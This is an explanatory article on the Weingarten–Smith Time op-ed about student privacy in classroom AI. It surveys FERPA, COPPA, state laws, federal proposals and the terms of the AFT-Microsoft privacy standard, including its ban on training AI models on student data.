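# Randi Weingarten and Brad Smith's Time op-ed on student privacy rules for classroom AI

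## What did Weingarten and Smith argue, and who are they?

On 3 December 2026, *Time* published *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, an opinion article by Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. They argue that the United States can lead both in developing artificial intelligence and in protecting the students who use it, but that "the window of opportunity is closing". Searches found no complete copy of the article, so the positions on Congress, the states, school districts and companies set out below come from Weingarten and Smith's other dated statements and may differ from what the op-ed proposes.

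In the week the op-ed came out, Weingarten had called for a pause on the most dangerous AI development on 1 December, and Microsoft had published a guide for families and schools, "Understanding AI for Schools", on 2 December. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026), the guide covers how the company's classroom products work and how much control administrators have over them. Weingarten and Smith had also recently negotiated privacy rules themselves. In September they had announced the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard (the Standard), ten principles that a district, the local public body that runs schools and signs their technology contracts, can write into its agreement with Microsoft.

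### The authors and their organisations

Weingarten leads the AFT, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. In its 9 September 2026 release announcing the Standard, the union said it has 1.8 million members, including school support staff, university faculty, government employees, nurses and early childhood educators as well as teachers. It also runs the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training body funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

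Weingarten supports some uses of AI in schools and opposes others, and her emphasis has shifted. In the summer of 2025, the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies building AI for schools. Less than a year later, it was trying to keep much student use of AI out of classrooms, according to Sparks's (2026) Education Week article, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*. In a speech at the National Press Club on 27 May 2026, Weingarten called for a total ban on screens from kindergarten through second grade, a ban in elementary school on student-facing AI (tools that students use themselves, rather than staff-only tools), and a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. Her ten-point plan also included an enforceable privacy standard.

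Smith is Microsoft's vice chair and president. According to the company's page of *Brad Smith posts*, he is responsible for representing it on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, digital safety, human rights and several other issues involving technology and public policy. Microsoft has a direct commercial interest in the subject, since it sells schools software that includes Copilot Chat, a chatbot with a "Study and Learn" mode meant to guide students through a problem without doing the work for them.

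Microsoft had spent much of 2026 making the case for AI in education. In June Microsoft (2026) reported that 87% of educators and education leaders, and 79% of students, agreed that knowing how to use AI effectively and responsibly mattered for students' futures. Microsoft sells AI products, however, and people who think the skill matters do not necessarily want a chatbot in a fourth-grade classroom. Microsoft's *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) also reported that roughly one in three teachers lack confidence in using AI well, and acknowledged that many worry about cheating, data privacy and student safety.

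### What a classroom AI tool collects, and what training does with it

The most obvious data are the words people type. When a student enters a question or pastes in a draft essay, that text, called a prompt, goes to the company's servers along with any instructions the teacher or the software has added. A teacher might upload lesson plans, a spreadsheet of grades or thirty essays for feedback. The login links all of this to a name, a school and often a grade level.

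Software also records behaviour that nobody typed in. *Logged In, Left Behind* (Clarke, 2026), a law-journal post on student privacy, describes 2 Hour Learning, the platform behind the private Alpha School, where some fourth graders in Austin, Texas, learn from software instead of a teacher. The platform logs every click, wrong answer and pause. Clarke adds that public schools across the country use milder systems of this kind, such as DreamBox and Lexia Core5. Over a year, a log of pauses amounts to a fairly detailed record of what a child finds hard.

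Chat records can be even more sensitive. Millions of students bring chatbots their emotional troubles and personal questions as well as schoolwork, often without knowing where the conversations end up, Gecker (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*. The National Education Association (NEA), the country's largest teachers' union, advises districts in its guidance on *student and educator data privacy* to tell families which AI tools they use, what data those tools need, and how that data is collected, stored and used.

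How a company uses the data it collects matters as much as which data it collects. Suppose a ninth grader asks a chatbot to comment on an essay about her parents' divorce. The model behind the chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. The software uses the parameters to compute a reply to the essay, without changing them. The company may keep a copy of the essay in a database so that the student can reopen the conversation or the school can look into misuse. The company can find that copy, show it to a parent and delete it.

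Training means using data to build or alter a model. Here the company would add the essay to a collection of other texts and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters until its predictions fit the collection better. The essay then has a small effect on a great many parameters, and nobody can locate its influence in any one place. Deleting the original does not reverse the adjustments. The dependable way to remove the essay's influence is to train again without it, which is expensive for a large model. Models also sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them for strangers. The risk for any one essay is small, but it rises if the text is unusual or appears in the collection many times.

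Some uses are harder to classify. A maths tutor that remembers a student's mistakes to choose the next exercise is delivering the service, so long as the record stays with that student. If the company pools the mistakes of a million students to build a better tutor, it is training. Staff might also read conversations to decide which features to develop, or an advertising system might draw on them, without changing a model. A promise not to train therefore still allows many other uses of student data unless it also limits them. Gecker reports that Microsoft also agreed not to sell the data or use it for advertising or product development, and that its ban on training has a narrow exception for data that could help protect students.

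Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) listed the use of student work for training first among its concerns about classroom AI. It noted that AI companies, which are always looking for training data, did not have to disclose exactly where they got it. A parent who suspects that a company has trained on a child's essay has no practical way to find out. That is a reason to want some outside inspection behind any rule, whoever writes it.

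### What they have asked of lawmakers, districts and companies

The "rules" in the op-ed's headline could mean statutes or contract terms. Weingarten has asked for both, and she asked for statutes first. After attending a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, she issued an AFT statement with a headline demanding that Congress act and "Not Leave AI Oversight to the Companies that Created It". When she announced the Standard with Microsoft, one of those companies, three years later, she still described it as a step toward legislation. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* for Fortune, reported that she said "I want to have safeguards in law" and called the agreement "a very important first step".

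Weingarten wants more from the federal government than privacy rules. In *Tapping the Brakes on Devices* (2026), an essay for the journal Democracy, she acknowledges that public education has always been a state and local responsibility but says the federal government has a vital role in funding, civil rights enforcement and research. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), her statement of 1 December, she asked for enforceable public standards and independent oversight of AI in general, and wrote that voluntary assurances from companies are not enough.

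Weingarten has not expected much of this to happen. Congress had passed no AI rules for schools by late July 2026, Turner (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools*. A year earlier, in Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), Weingarten had predicted that regulation would come "state by state" and said of rules for schools, "I don't think there's going to be any federal ones". By then the AFT had fought to keep a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws out of a federal budget bill. In *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, a column that followed her May speech, she compared hoping for help from the Trump administration to waiting for Godot and complained that too many state education leaders were keeping their heads down.

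Her proposals have made the most headway in school districts. According to the AFT, Los Angeles and New York City have both adopted frameworks similar to the one in her speech. She wants companies to make binding, independently certified commitments before they are allowed into classrooms. She argues that the federal privacy laws for health and education records "never envisioned the advent of AI", and that companies must take responsibility for their products until that gap is closed.

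Smith's reported remarks from September are about contracts. He said that Microsoft would extend the agreement to every school district in the country, and he summed up its thirty pages as "privacy, safety, and transparency". In the remarks that the AFT and Fortune carried, he did not ask Congress or any state for a law. His colleague Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft Elevate, the division that works with schools, came closest to doing so. "Until those rules are on the books", he told EdSurge in an interview that appears in Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2 December 2026), companies need to build standards of this kind together with unions and school systems. Spelhaug evidently expects legislation, but that is easier than backing a particular bill, and it is hard to judge a company's support for privacy rules until it specifies the rules it supports.

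A contract might even make a law less likely. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), the children's advocacy group Fairplay credited the agreement with important privacy protections but feared it would "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they need not restrict AI in schools. (The UFT is the United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's New York City affiliate.) Weingarten plainly does not want that outcome. On 8 December, answering an attack by Vice President JD Vance, she wrote in *Response to JD Vance's Misinformation* (2026) that in an ideal world the president and vice president would find a solution for all students, and that the union had acted because they had not. Even so, a legislator who would rather avoid the subject can now point to the Standard.

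### Can a country lead in both?

Whether the op-ed's first claim holds depends on what "lead in developing AI" means. If it means building the most capable general models, then keeping student data out of training probably makes little difference, because such models learn from enormous amounts of text, and essays by American schoolchildren would be a small and not especially instructive addition. The companies' conduct fits this reading. Microsoft agreed to give up the data and Anthropic has since adopted the same standard, which they would be unlikely to have done if they thought student data was decisive. A less flattering interpretation is that the promise may prohibit something the companies had little wish to do.

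Privacy rules may also help companies sell their products. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles followed with restrictions for students of all ages. Microsoft announced its agreement with the unions about a week later. Spelhaug told Keierleber that AI was "moving faster than the trust that we need to build", and that the standards were a chance to answer some of the sceptics' concerns. On this view, adoption depends on protection, so the two don't conflict. By the start of December, only about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms to their contracts. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who had campaigned for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger".

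The trade-off is more real for products made specifically for schools. A tutoring system improves by learning from children's errors, and a strict privacy rule withholds records of those errors from developers. Developers could pay volunteers, run studies with parents' consent or generate artificial examples, but these methods are slower or less faithful than collecting logs from every classroom. A country that protects students well might end up with somewhat weaker educational software, at least for a while. The protection could be worth that, and supporters would make a stronger case for the rules if they acknowledged the trade-off.

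Weingarten's idea of protection also covers more than data. She wants younger children to use AI far less, while Microsoft wants schools to use its products. A second-grade classroom with no screens would satisfy her but earn Microsoft nothing. Privacy terms are the part of the programme that both can agree on without giving up much.

Weingarten's statement of 1 December, published two days before the op-ed, is the hardest to reconcile with a claim about leadership in AI, if leading means reaching the most powerful systems first. She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier (most advanced) systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until independently verified safeguards exist. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities, and wrote that competition among nations must not become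 an excuse for failing to protect the public.

The two positions are compatible only if the first is read narrowly. Weingarten limited the pause to systems with potentially catastrophic risks, and said it was neither a call to abandon AI nor a reason to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards. She welcomed AI that helps a teacher teach or a scientist make a discovery. Someone could agree with all of this and still want the United States to lead in useful, well-governed AI, but a technology company's president and most readers of *Time* probably would not understand the phrase that way. The pause would also apply to firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which help to fund her union's Academy, so her stance at least does not look like a favour to the union's backers.

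### What might be closing the window

Weingarten and Smith's other statements suggest several pressures, including the pace of the technology. Weingarten wrote on 1 December that AI development was "outpacing our ability to understand, control or govern it", and Spelhaug's remark about trust is a milder version of the same concern. The pace matters for student data because training is hard to reverse. A law passed in 2028 could require a company to delete the essays it has stored, but removing their influence from models trained in 2026 would be difficult.

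Other parts of the problem are less urgent than the metaphor implies. THE Journal reported that since 1 November, districts have been able to add the Standard's protections to existing Microsoft agreements without renegotiating them. Schools that adopt AI early are evidently not locked into bad terms, as long as the vendor is willing to change them.

States could lose the power to regulate AI. The ten-year moratorium failed in 2025, but the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that President Trump had joined the industry in pushing to block state regulation. If that effort succeeds while Congress still has no rules, the approach Weingarten thought most promising will no longer be available, and student privacy will depend much more on contracts. This seems the best reason to believe the op-ed's warning. It is also awkward for an article co-written by a technology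 executive, since the pressure comes partly from his industry.

Weingarten's record gives some reason for caution about the op-ed's claim that the time to act is limited. She urged Congress to act in 2023 and it did not, yet three years later she could still negotiate protections and ask for a law. The claim is also hard to test because the op-ed doesn't say when that time runs out. The closest thing to a deadline is the end of New York's one-year moratorium, around September 2027, when the country's largest school system will have to decide whether to allow student-facing AI back into its lower grades, and on what terms.

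## What does US law already protect, and where does it stop?

*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports Weingarten's complaint that federal privacy law "never envisioned the advent of AI". This is true of the main education statute, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which Congress passed in 1974. But FERPA already forbids much of what a company might want to do with a student's work, and regulators have recently considered AI training under a second statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The more serious weaknesses are that FERPA mostly binds schools rather than software companies, and that COPPA covers only children under 13.

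### FERPA: records, consent and "school officials"

FERPA applies to schools and districts that receive money from the US Department of Education, which means practically all public ones. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Cole, 2021), describes two central duties. A school must let parents see their child's education records and may not release those records, or identifying details from them, without the parents' written consent. The rights to see records and consent to their release pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

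A document is an education record if it directly relates to a student and the school, or someone acting for the school, maintains it. Grades, transcripts, discipline files and the school's health records on its students all qualify. A teacher's private notes don't qualify if no one else except a substitute can see them.

FERPA's coverage of homework is less certain. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), parents objected to pupils marking one another's papers and calling out the grades. The Supreme Court ruled that those grades were not yet education records, because to "maintain" a record suggested keeping it in a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. The Court did not decide whether FERPA protects grades on individual assignments once pupils have handed in the work.

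The definitions are otherwise broad. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, a record can be in any medium, and identifying information includes any detail that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student. A conversation that an AI company stores on a district's behalf can therefore be an education record, in which case the district would have to let a parent read it within 45 days of a request.

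Weingarten is right that FERPA fits the training of AI models much less well. The law gives parents the right to inspect a record and challenge its accuracy, but a trained model contains no separate entry about their child to inspect or correct.

Schools can disclose some student information without consent. They can release "directory information", such as names and addresses, if they have told parents what it includes and given them a chance to refuse. They can also release de-identified data, which has had the details that identify a particular student removed. For classroom software, though, districts mostly rely on the "school official" exception.

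The exception originally brought to mind teachers and counsellors. The U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) rule wrote outside contractors into it. A vendor can now receive records without parental consent if it meets four conditions, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists:

- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
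- The district has direct control over how it uses and keeps the records.
- It uses the records only for the purpose for which the district shared them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.
- It meets the criteria for a school official with a "legitimate educational interest" that the district sets out in its annual notice to parents.

A signed contract will usually establish "direct control," even though the term suggests close supervision. Sometimes a company's standard terms of service are enough, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014). Clarke considers this the central weakness of the law, because a school can designate a commercial AI platform as a school official with one contractual clause and then do little to oversee it.

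The limits on purpose do rule out some uses. In one of the department's examples, a company that runs a district's cafeteria accounts may not sell the list of students or use their meal choices to advertise food to them. By the same reasoning, a vendor given a named student's essay to comment on could not use it to train a general-purpose model unless the district had authorised that.

The 2014 guidance gives vendors more freedom in two cases. A company may use student data, even in identifiable form, to improve its delivery of the service the district hired it to provide; the department mentions spam filtering and usage monitoring. Once the company has removed all direct and indirect identifiers from its usage data, it may also use that data to develop new products, unless its contract forbids this. The department's example is an online tutor that collects success rates, time online and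 keystrokes. The example was written about 2014 software, but the data it describes is close to what a developer would want for an AI tutor.

How much protection de-identification gives is disputed. Federal regulation requires whoever releases the data to reasonably determine that nobody could identify a student from them, taking into account earlier releases and other available information. Clarke understates this standard by describing it as little more than deleting a list of identifiers. However, the school or company makes the determination about its own data, usually with nobody checking.

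This judgement is also hard to make about prose. Sparks imagines a pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asking the same AI tool for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after returning from Maine. Someone could connect the two texts even if neither contained a name. Studies have shown that AI models can often re-identify people in this way, although Sparks notes that none has used student data.

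### Who enforces FERPA

Parents cannot sue a school for breaking FERPA, as the Supreme Court settled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). Their main recourse is a complaint to the Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office. If the office finds that a school has a policy or practice of violating the law, it tells the school what to change and by when. If the school refuses, the department can issue a cease-and-desist order, withhold federal funds or end the school's eligibility for them, and the Justice Department can sue.

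According to Clarke, the Department of Education had never imposed a financial penalty under FERPA as of 2025. One reason may be that taking money from a district would hurt the pupils whose privacy it had failed to protect.

In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) sent California's state superintendent the outcome of a ten-month inquiry into whether numerous local districts were violating FERPA. But these inquiries target public education bodies. FERPA's one real sanction against outsiders is indirect. If a third party improperly passes on student records, the school must stop sharing records with it for at least five years. Enforcement may also weaken. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, write that the Trump administration is moving, closing or redeploying parts of the department, including the privacy office.

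The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires districts to notify parents and let them opt out before anyone collects students' personal information for marketing. The law offers little protection with AI because it exempts information that schools collect solely to develop, evaluate or provide educational products. That exemption would probably cover information collected to improve an AI tutor.

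### COPPA: direct duties on companies, up to age 13

COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998, regulates companies directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule. The rule covers commercial websites and online services if they are directed to children under 13 or if their operators know they are collecting personal information from a child that young.

Such a company must notify parents and obtain "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. "Verifiable" means the company must take reasonable steps to confirm that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can review what the company has collected, delete it and stop further collection. The company may not demand more information than a child reasonably needs to give to take part in an activity.

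COPPA's age limit excludes most secondary school students. For example, the law doesn't protect a ninth grader who tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce.

Collecting consent from every younger pupil's parents would be slow, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets schools consent on their behalf. A company that has explained its practices to a school may presume that the school's authorisation is based on the parents' consent. But the FTC limits this to information that the company collects for an educational purpose "and for no other commercial purpose", so a school cannot agree on a parent's behalf to let a company use a nine-year-old's data for advertising.

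The FTC applied that limit in 2023 to Edmodo, an online classroom platform. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks to Send a Message About COPPA and Schools* explains that the agency alleged Edmodo had used children's information to serve advertising, and objected to how Edmodo had left privacy notices to teachers. According to Clarke, the resulting order required Edmodo to delete AI models and algorithms that it had trained on unlawfully collected student data. Such an order is much easier to give about a classroom app than about a general-purpose model used by hundreds of millions of people.

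The FTC has since updated its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The amended rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. It is now in full effect, as Dupree and Bates (2026) confirm in *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*. Shortly before the deadline, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency was "willing and eager" to enforce the rule, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*.

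In its commentary on the amendments, the agency wrote that disclosing a child's personal information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to an online service and requires consent, according to a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). Federal privacy regulation therefore already covers AI to some extent, at least for young children. But the passage is about giving data to other companies, and it does not settle whether a company that both runs the classroom tool and builds the model can train on data it has collected itself. If a school gave the consent, the answer depends on whether improving the model counts as an educational purpose, and a vendor and a parent could easily disagree about that.

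The FTC could have answered some of these questions but chose to wait. In 2024 it proposed writing the school-consent exception into the rule, along with definitions of "school" and of a school-authorised educational purpose. It then dropped those proposals for the time being because the Department of Education had announced plans to amend the FERPA regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. As of July 2026, FERPA's definitions had not changed since December 2011, and the FTC was still relying on its older guidance for schools while it waited for the amendments.

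### What state laws add

California took the more direct route in 2014 with its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which regulates companies that run online services designed and marketed for schools. The law covers students through the end of high school. According to Hurkadli and Stewart, its main provisions bar a company from selling students' information, using what it learns through its product for targeted advertising, or building a profile of a student except for educational purposes. The law also limits disclosure of the information to others. These duties apply whether or not the district negotiated a good contract.

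SOPIPA is less clear about training. It allows a company to use student information to maintain and improve its own service, which could be read to include improving a model. Hurkadli and Stewart report that California has considered an amendment to stop companies from training AI models on student data, which suggests that the existing law doesn't clearly prohibit it.

Other states address different problems. A 2022 Minnesota law generally bars schools and technology providers from using school-issued devices to track students' locations, switch on cameras and microphones, or monitor what students type and browse. It makes exceptions for purposes such as responding to an imminent threat. The law restricts data collection, which FERPA barely addresses. Idaho has confirmed that its student privacy laws cover generative AI and requires each district to adopt a policy with safeguards for privacy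 and data security.

Hurkadli and Stewart count at least 20 states with protections similar to SOPIPA's. Clarke counts more than 13 states, as of early 2025, whose student privacy laws supplement FERPA. By either count, many students live in states without a comparable law.

### One essay, several laws

Suppose a sixth-grade teacher in California pastes an 11-year-old's essay about a family holiday into an AI tool and asks how to mark it. The first question is whether the essay is an education record under FERPA. It is about the pupil and her family, and the school has collected it. After the *Owasso* decision, it is arguable whether work that a teacher has not filed anywhere counts, but a cautious district would assume that FERPA applies.

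Deleting the pupil's name might not change that. If the essay mentions the lake, the broken arm and the new stepfather, plenty of people at the school could tell who wrote it. Quiz scores are much easier to de-identify than a story.

Under FERPA, sending an identifiable essay to an AI company is a disclosure, so the district needs either a parent's consent or an exception. The school-official exception would work if the district had approved the tool under suitable terms, but probably not if the teacher had simply opened an account and clicked "accept". Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, says in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) that teachers can very rarely consent to sharing student data with an outside company. She adds that a vendor cannot declare itself FERPA-compliant, because the law governs the district,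 and the district has to tell the company which exception it is using.

Anthropic ran into this problem after it launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its AI assistant for school staff, on 14 July 2026. It suggested that staff upload student rosters, attendance and diagnostic data to plan lessons. It promised not to train its models on this data and described its data protections as aligned with FERPA. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, objected that the company had bypassed the district officials who were supposed to vet such tools.

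On 28 August Anthropic revised its announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, replacing the examples with ones that used de-identified classroom data. It added a note that "using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district". The same day, it launched a version that districts could set up for their own staff. The *Claude for Teachers* support page now tells teachers with individual accounts to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to make that decision.

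In Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the customer acknowledges that Anthropic has a legitimate educational interest in the student data, acts as a school official and processes the data under the customer's direct control. These terms repeat FERPA's conditions almost word for word. A district that accepts the agreement can meet those conditions, but a sixth-grade teacher who accepts it alone may not have the authority to meet them.

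Even if Anthropic kept every commitment it made about the essay, including its promise not to train on it, the district could still have broken FERPA when its teacher uploaded the essay.

COPPA adds little protection here, even though the pupil is only 11. It covers information that companies collect online from children, and in this case an adult typed in the essay. If the pupil had pasted it into a chatbot herself, COPPA would apply to the company, and FERPA's limits on disclosure would be less relevant, because she would be the one disclosing the essay.

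SOPIPA would probably cover Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic markets to schools, and would prohibit the company from selling the essay or using it to target advertising. The law exempts general-audience services, so it probably wouldn't cover the teacher's personal account with a consumer chatbot, which is also the account least likely to come with a district contract. In Connecticut, the district would have to check a separate state student-data law before anyone used student information in Claude, as the law firm Shipman & Goodwin advised its clients in *Anthropic Launches Free Claude for Teachers AI Tool*.

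If the girl's parents found out, they could ask the district what it had shared and complain to the Department of Education, but they could not sue under FERPA.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

The Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act is the school bill that comes closest to addressing these problems. According to the Senate HELP Committee's summary, it would broaden FERPA's definition of education records, let parents see parts of technology contracts before districts sign them, and set up a process for writing model privacy terms. It would also create a federal list of vendors that had violated student privacy requirements and keep each company on it for five years.

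The list would give companies a reason to worry about violating FERPA, and the model terms would help districts that cannot afford a specialist lawyer. The training provision in the summary is much narrower. It would prohibit using student photographs to train facial recognition systems without parental consent, but the summary mentions no equivalent rule for essays or chat records, and no right for parents to sue.

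Congress has also been considering COPPA 2.0, a revision of COPPA that would expand the definition of personal information and restrict profiling. Its Senate sponsors also want to extend protection to teenagers aged 13 to 16, which would close the largest gap in the present law. Hurkadli and Stewart still find the wider package of children's bills inadequate, partly because it does not address usage data that are defined as neither personal information nor education records. They write that no clear rule prevents a company from training a model on how long students linger on a page.

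The White House has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from the budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration also needed Congress to act. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The framework would let states keep their general laws protecting children and their rules for how public bodies, including schools, use AI. It also recommended that Congress confirm that existing children's privacy protections apply to AI.

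On those terms, a law such as SOPIPA would probably survive, because it regulates student data regardless of the technology. A new state law that specifically prohibited AI developers from training on student work would be at greater risk. Much would depend on the wording of any statute Congress passed. As of late July 2026, Congress had enacted no AI rules for schools.

### One national rule or many state ones?

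The best argument for a national rule is that a child's privacy should not depend on which state she lives in. A national rule would also help districts, which used an average of 2,982 educational technology products in the 2024–25 school year, according to figures cited by Hurkadli and Stewart. No small district can properly examine that many. A federal law that banned selling student data or training on it without permission would protect pupils even where nobody had read the contract. Companies also have reason to want a uniform rule, since each additional state law means more legal work, which is a greater burden for a start-up than for Microsoft.

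The cost is easy to exaggerate, though, because many states copied California and their laws resemble one another. Companies have also found ways to handle the differences. Anthropic, for example, uses one set of school terms nationwide and adds an addendum for public schools and districts that adapts those terms to the customer's state law.

States can also point out that they acted while Congress did not. California put direct duties on school technology companies in 2014, and federal student privacy law still has nothing comparable for pupils over 12. In written testimony to the House education committee, Cody Venzke urged Congress to build on the efforts of states and schools to address AI in education. But states can waive their own protections. Cole notes that during the pandemic, Connecticut's governor let the state's education commissioner waive student data privacy requirements so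 that online teaching could go ahead.

The two sides disagree more about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws, than about whether national rules are desirable. A federal minimum would protect students in states that have done nothing and leave California free to go further. A federal maximum would give companies the uniformity they want, but it would take protection away from some students unless it were at least as strict as the best state laws. Nothing Congress has considered so far looks that strict on AI training, so a minimum is the safer choice for students.

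## What does the agreement behind the op-ed require of Microsoft?

On 7 September 2026, Weingarten and Smith signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a contract between the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft. Its rule about AI training looks stricter than anything Congress has considered. A district benefits once it adds the terms to its own Microsoft agreement. The terms apply only to generative AI products (those that produce text, images or other content) that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for education.

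The contract has ten principles:

1. Microsoft may not train AI models on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety.
2. It may collect only the data that a product strictly needs.
3. The district and its students own the data, and the district controls how long Microsoft keeps it.
4. People must be able to review the AI's decisions, and Microsoft must explain how its products work.
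5. Microsoft must obtain independent certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours and fix violations.
6. It must encrypt the data, limit which employees can see it and have outsiders test its defences every year.
7. It must publish plain-language information for families.
8. Its products must be accessible and fair, and it must pay for an independent study of how well they serve different students.
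9. Districts control new features that affect privacy, and can take their data to another supplier.
10. The bans on training and on selling data outlast the contract.

The security terms are detailed but fairly ordinary for a large cloud company. For example, Microsoft must revoke an employee's access within 24 hours of their departure. The terms on training, data and product design go further, and small differences in their wording matter more.

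### Covered Data and the ban on training

"Student Data" means any information directly related to an identifiable student, including grades, discipline records, prompts, the AI's replies, behavioural patterns, device identifiers and location. When in doubt, Microsoft must treat information as Student Data. "Covered Data" also includes whatever teachers, administrators and the district own or produce in the products, so a teacher's lesson plan has the same protection from use in AI training as a pupil's essay. The essay is covered whether or not the school keeps it on file, which avoids the uncertainty about homework under FERPA.

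Microsoft may not use Covered Data to train, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. (Benchmarking means measuring a model's performance on a set of examples.) The definition of training includes any use of data that alters a model's behaviour, even if its parameters stay the same. For example, the ban would seem to apply if engineers read pupils' conversations, noticed that the AI tutor gave away answers too readily, and rewrote its standing instructions.

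Microsoft may not train on Covered Data, even if it has been de-identified or aggregated. It also may not use real essays as the pattern for artificial ones, but it may train on artificial data that it created without any of this material. The ban covers subsidiaries and subcontractors, but not another company's model that a user has connected independently. It also covers data that Microsoft collected before it signed, though Microsoft does not have to rebuild any model already trained on such data, if one exists.

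The Academy can ask for a written statement each year, signed by a senior Microsoft officer. The officer must confirm that no Covered Data went into training except under the safety exception, and that nothing Microsoft learned from the data has moved from its safety systems into other products. Microsoft is still vouching for itself, but an officer who has to sign the statement has a reason to check that it is true.

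### One essay, from upload to deletion

Unlike COPPA, the agreement has no upper age limit, so it would apply to the ninth grader who wants comments on an essay about her parents' divorce if her district has adopted the terms and she is using a product they cover.

When she starts a session, the product must show her that she is dealing with AI. Microsoft may take in the essay and her request, and details such as her school or class if the product needs them. Without the district's explicit written approval, it may not log her keystrokes, track her precise location, continuously monitor her attention or collect biometric data such as voice prints. A platform like Alpha School's, which logs every pause, would presumably need that approval. An addendum exempts Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise public speaking, as long as they process only the data they need for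 coaching.

These limits will be hard to apply to some Microsoft products. The company is piloting Learning Zone on Windows 11 devices and, as Sparks notes, promises teachers "real-time visibility into student activity". Depending on what the teacher's screen shows, that could be ordinary classroom supervision or continuous monitoring of attention, and the agreement defines neither. Sparks also points to Copilot Notebooks, which Microsoft promotes as a workspace built around students' own materials. A pupil who used it all year could upload most of her schoolwork.

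The model then generates comments on the essay. The essay and comments belong "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students"; the EDU Customer is usually the district. Microsoft may pass them to subcontractors to provide the service, disclose them where the law requires it, or share them to protect the safety of minors. It may not sell them or use them for advertising, research or product development.

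This ownership clause defines Microsoft's rights more clearly than anyone else's. It does not divide rights between the district and the student. Because Covered Data includes teachers' material, the clause, read literally, makes lesson plans the property of the district and its students rather than of the teachers who wrote them. It is odd that a union president signed this, and the wording is probably a drafting accident.

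Microsoft may also scan the essay for signs of danger. The safety exception covers self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence, bullying and security problems such as unauthorised access. If the girl writes that she no longer wants to be alive, Microsoft may keep that passage for as long as the safety purpose reasonably requires. It may also use the passage to evaluate or improve a safety classifier, a model that separates worrying messages from harmless ones. It may use only as much of her writing as it needs, and may not use the passage for profiling, advertising or general training. Microsoft has the burden of showing that it has met every condition.

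There is a good reason for the exception. A classifier trained only on adults' posts may miss the way a 14-year-old describes despair, and the consequences could be terrible. But the exception also gives Microsoft more freedom to keep and learn from the most private sentence in the essay than from any other.

The exception's boundary is blurry because the agreement allows safety functions to be part of a broader model. In a chatbot, much of the safe behaviour comes from the same parameters that produce the other replies. Improving that behaviour through training would alter the general model, which the agreement forbids except to the "limited extent" that Microsoft is improving a specific safeguard. An auditor would struggle to tell where the safeguard ended. Microsoft could avoid the problem by keeping its safety classifiers separate, but it doesn't have to.

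If the district has left memory on, the product might also save a note for later sessions, perhaps that the pupil struggles with conclusions or that her parents are separating. Microsoft may use the note only to serve her. She must be able to read it, erase it permanently, and use the product with memory off. Parents of younger pupils can exercise these rights through the district, which can also disable memory. A pupil can manage these notes herself, but she depends on the district to delete the essay.

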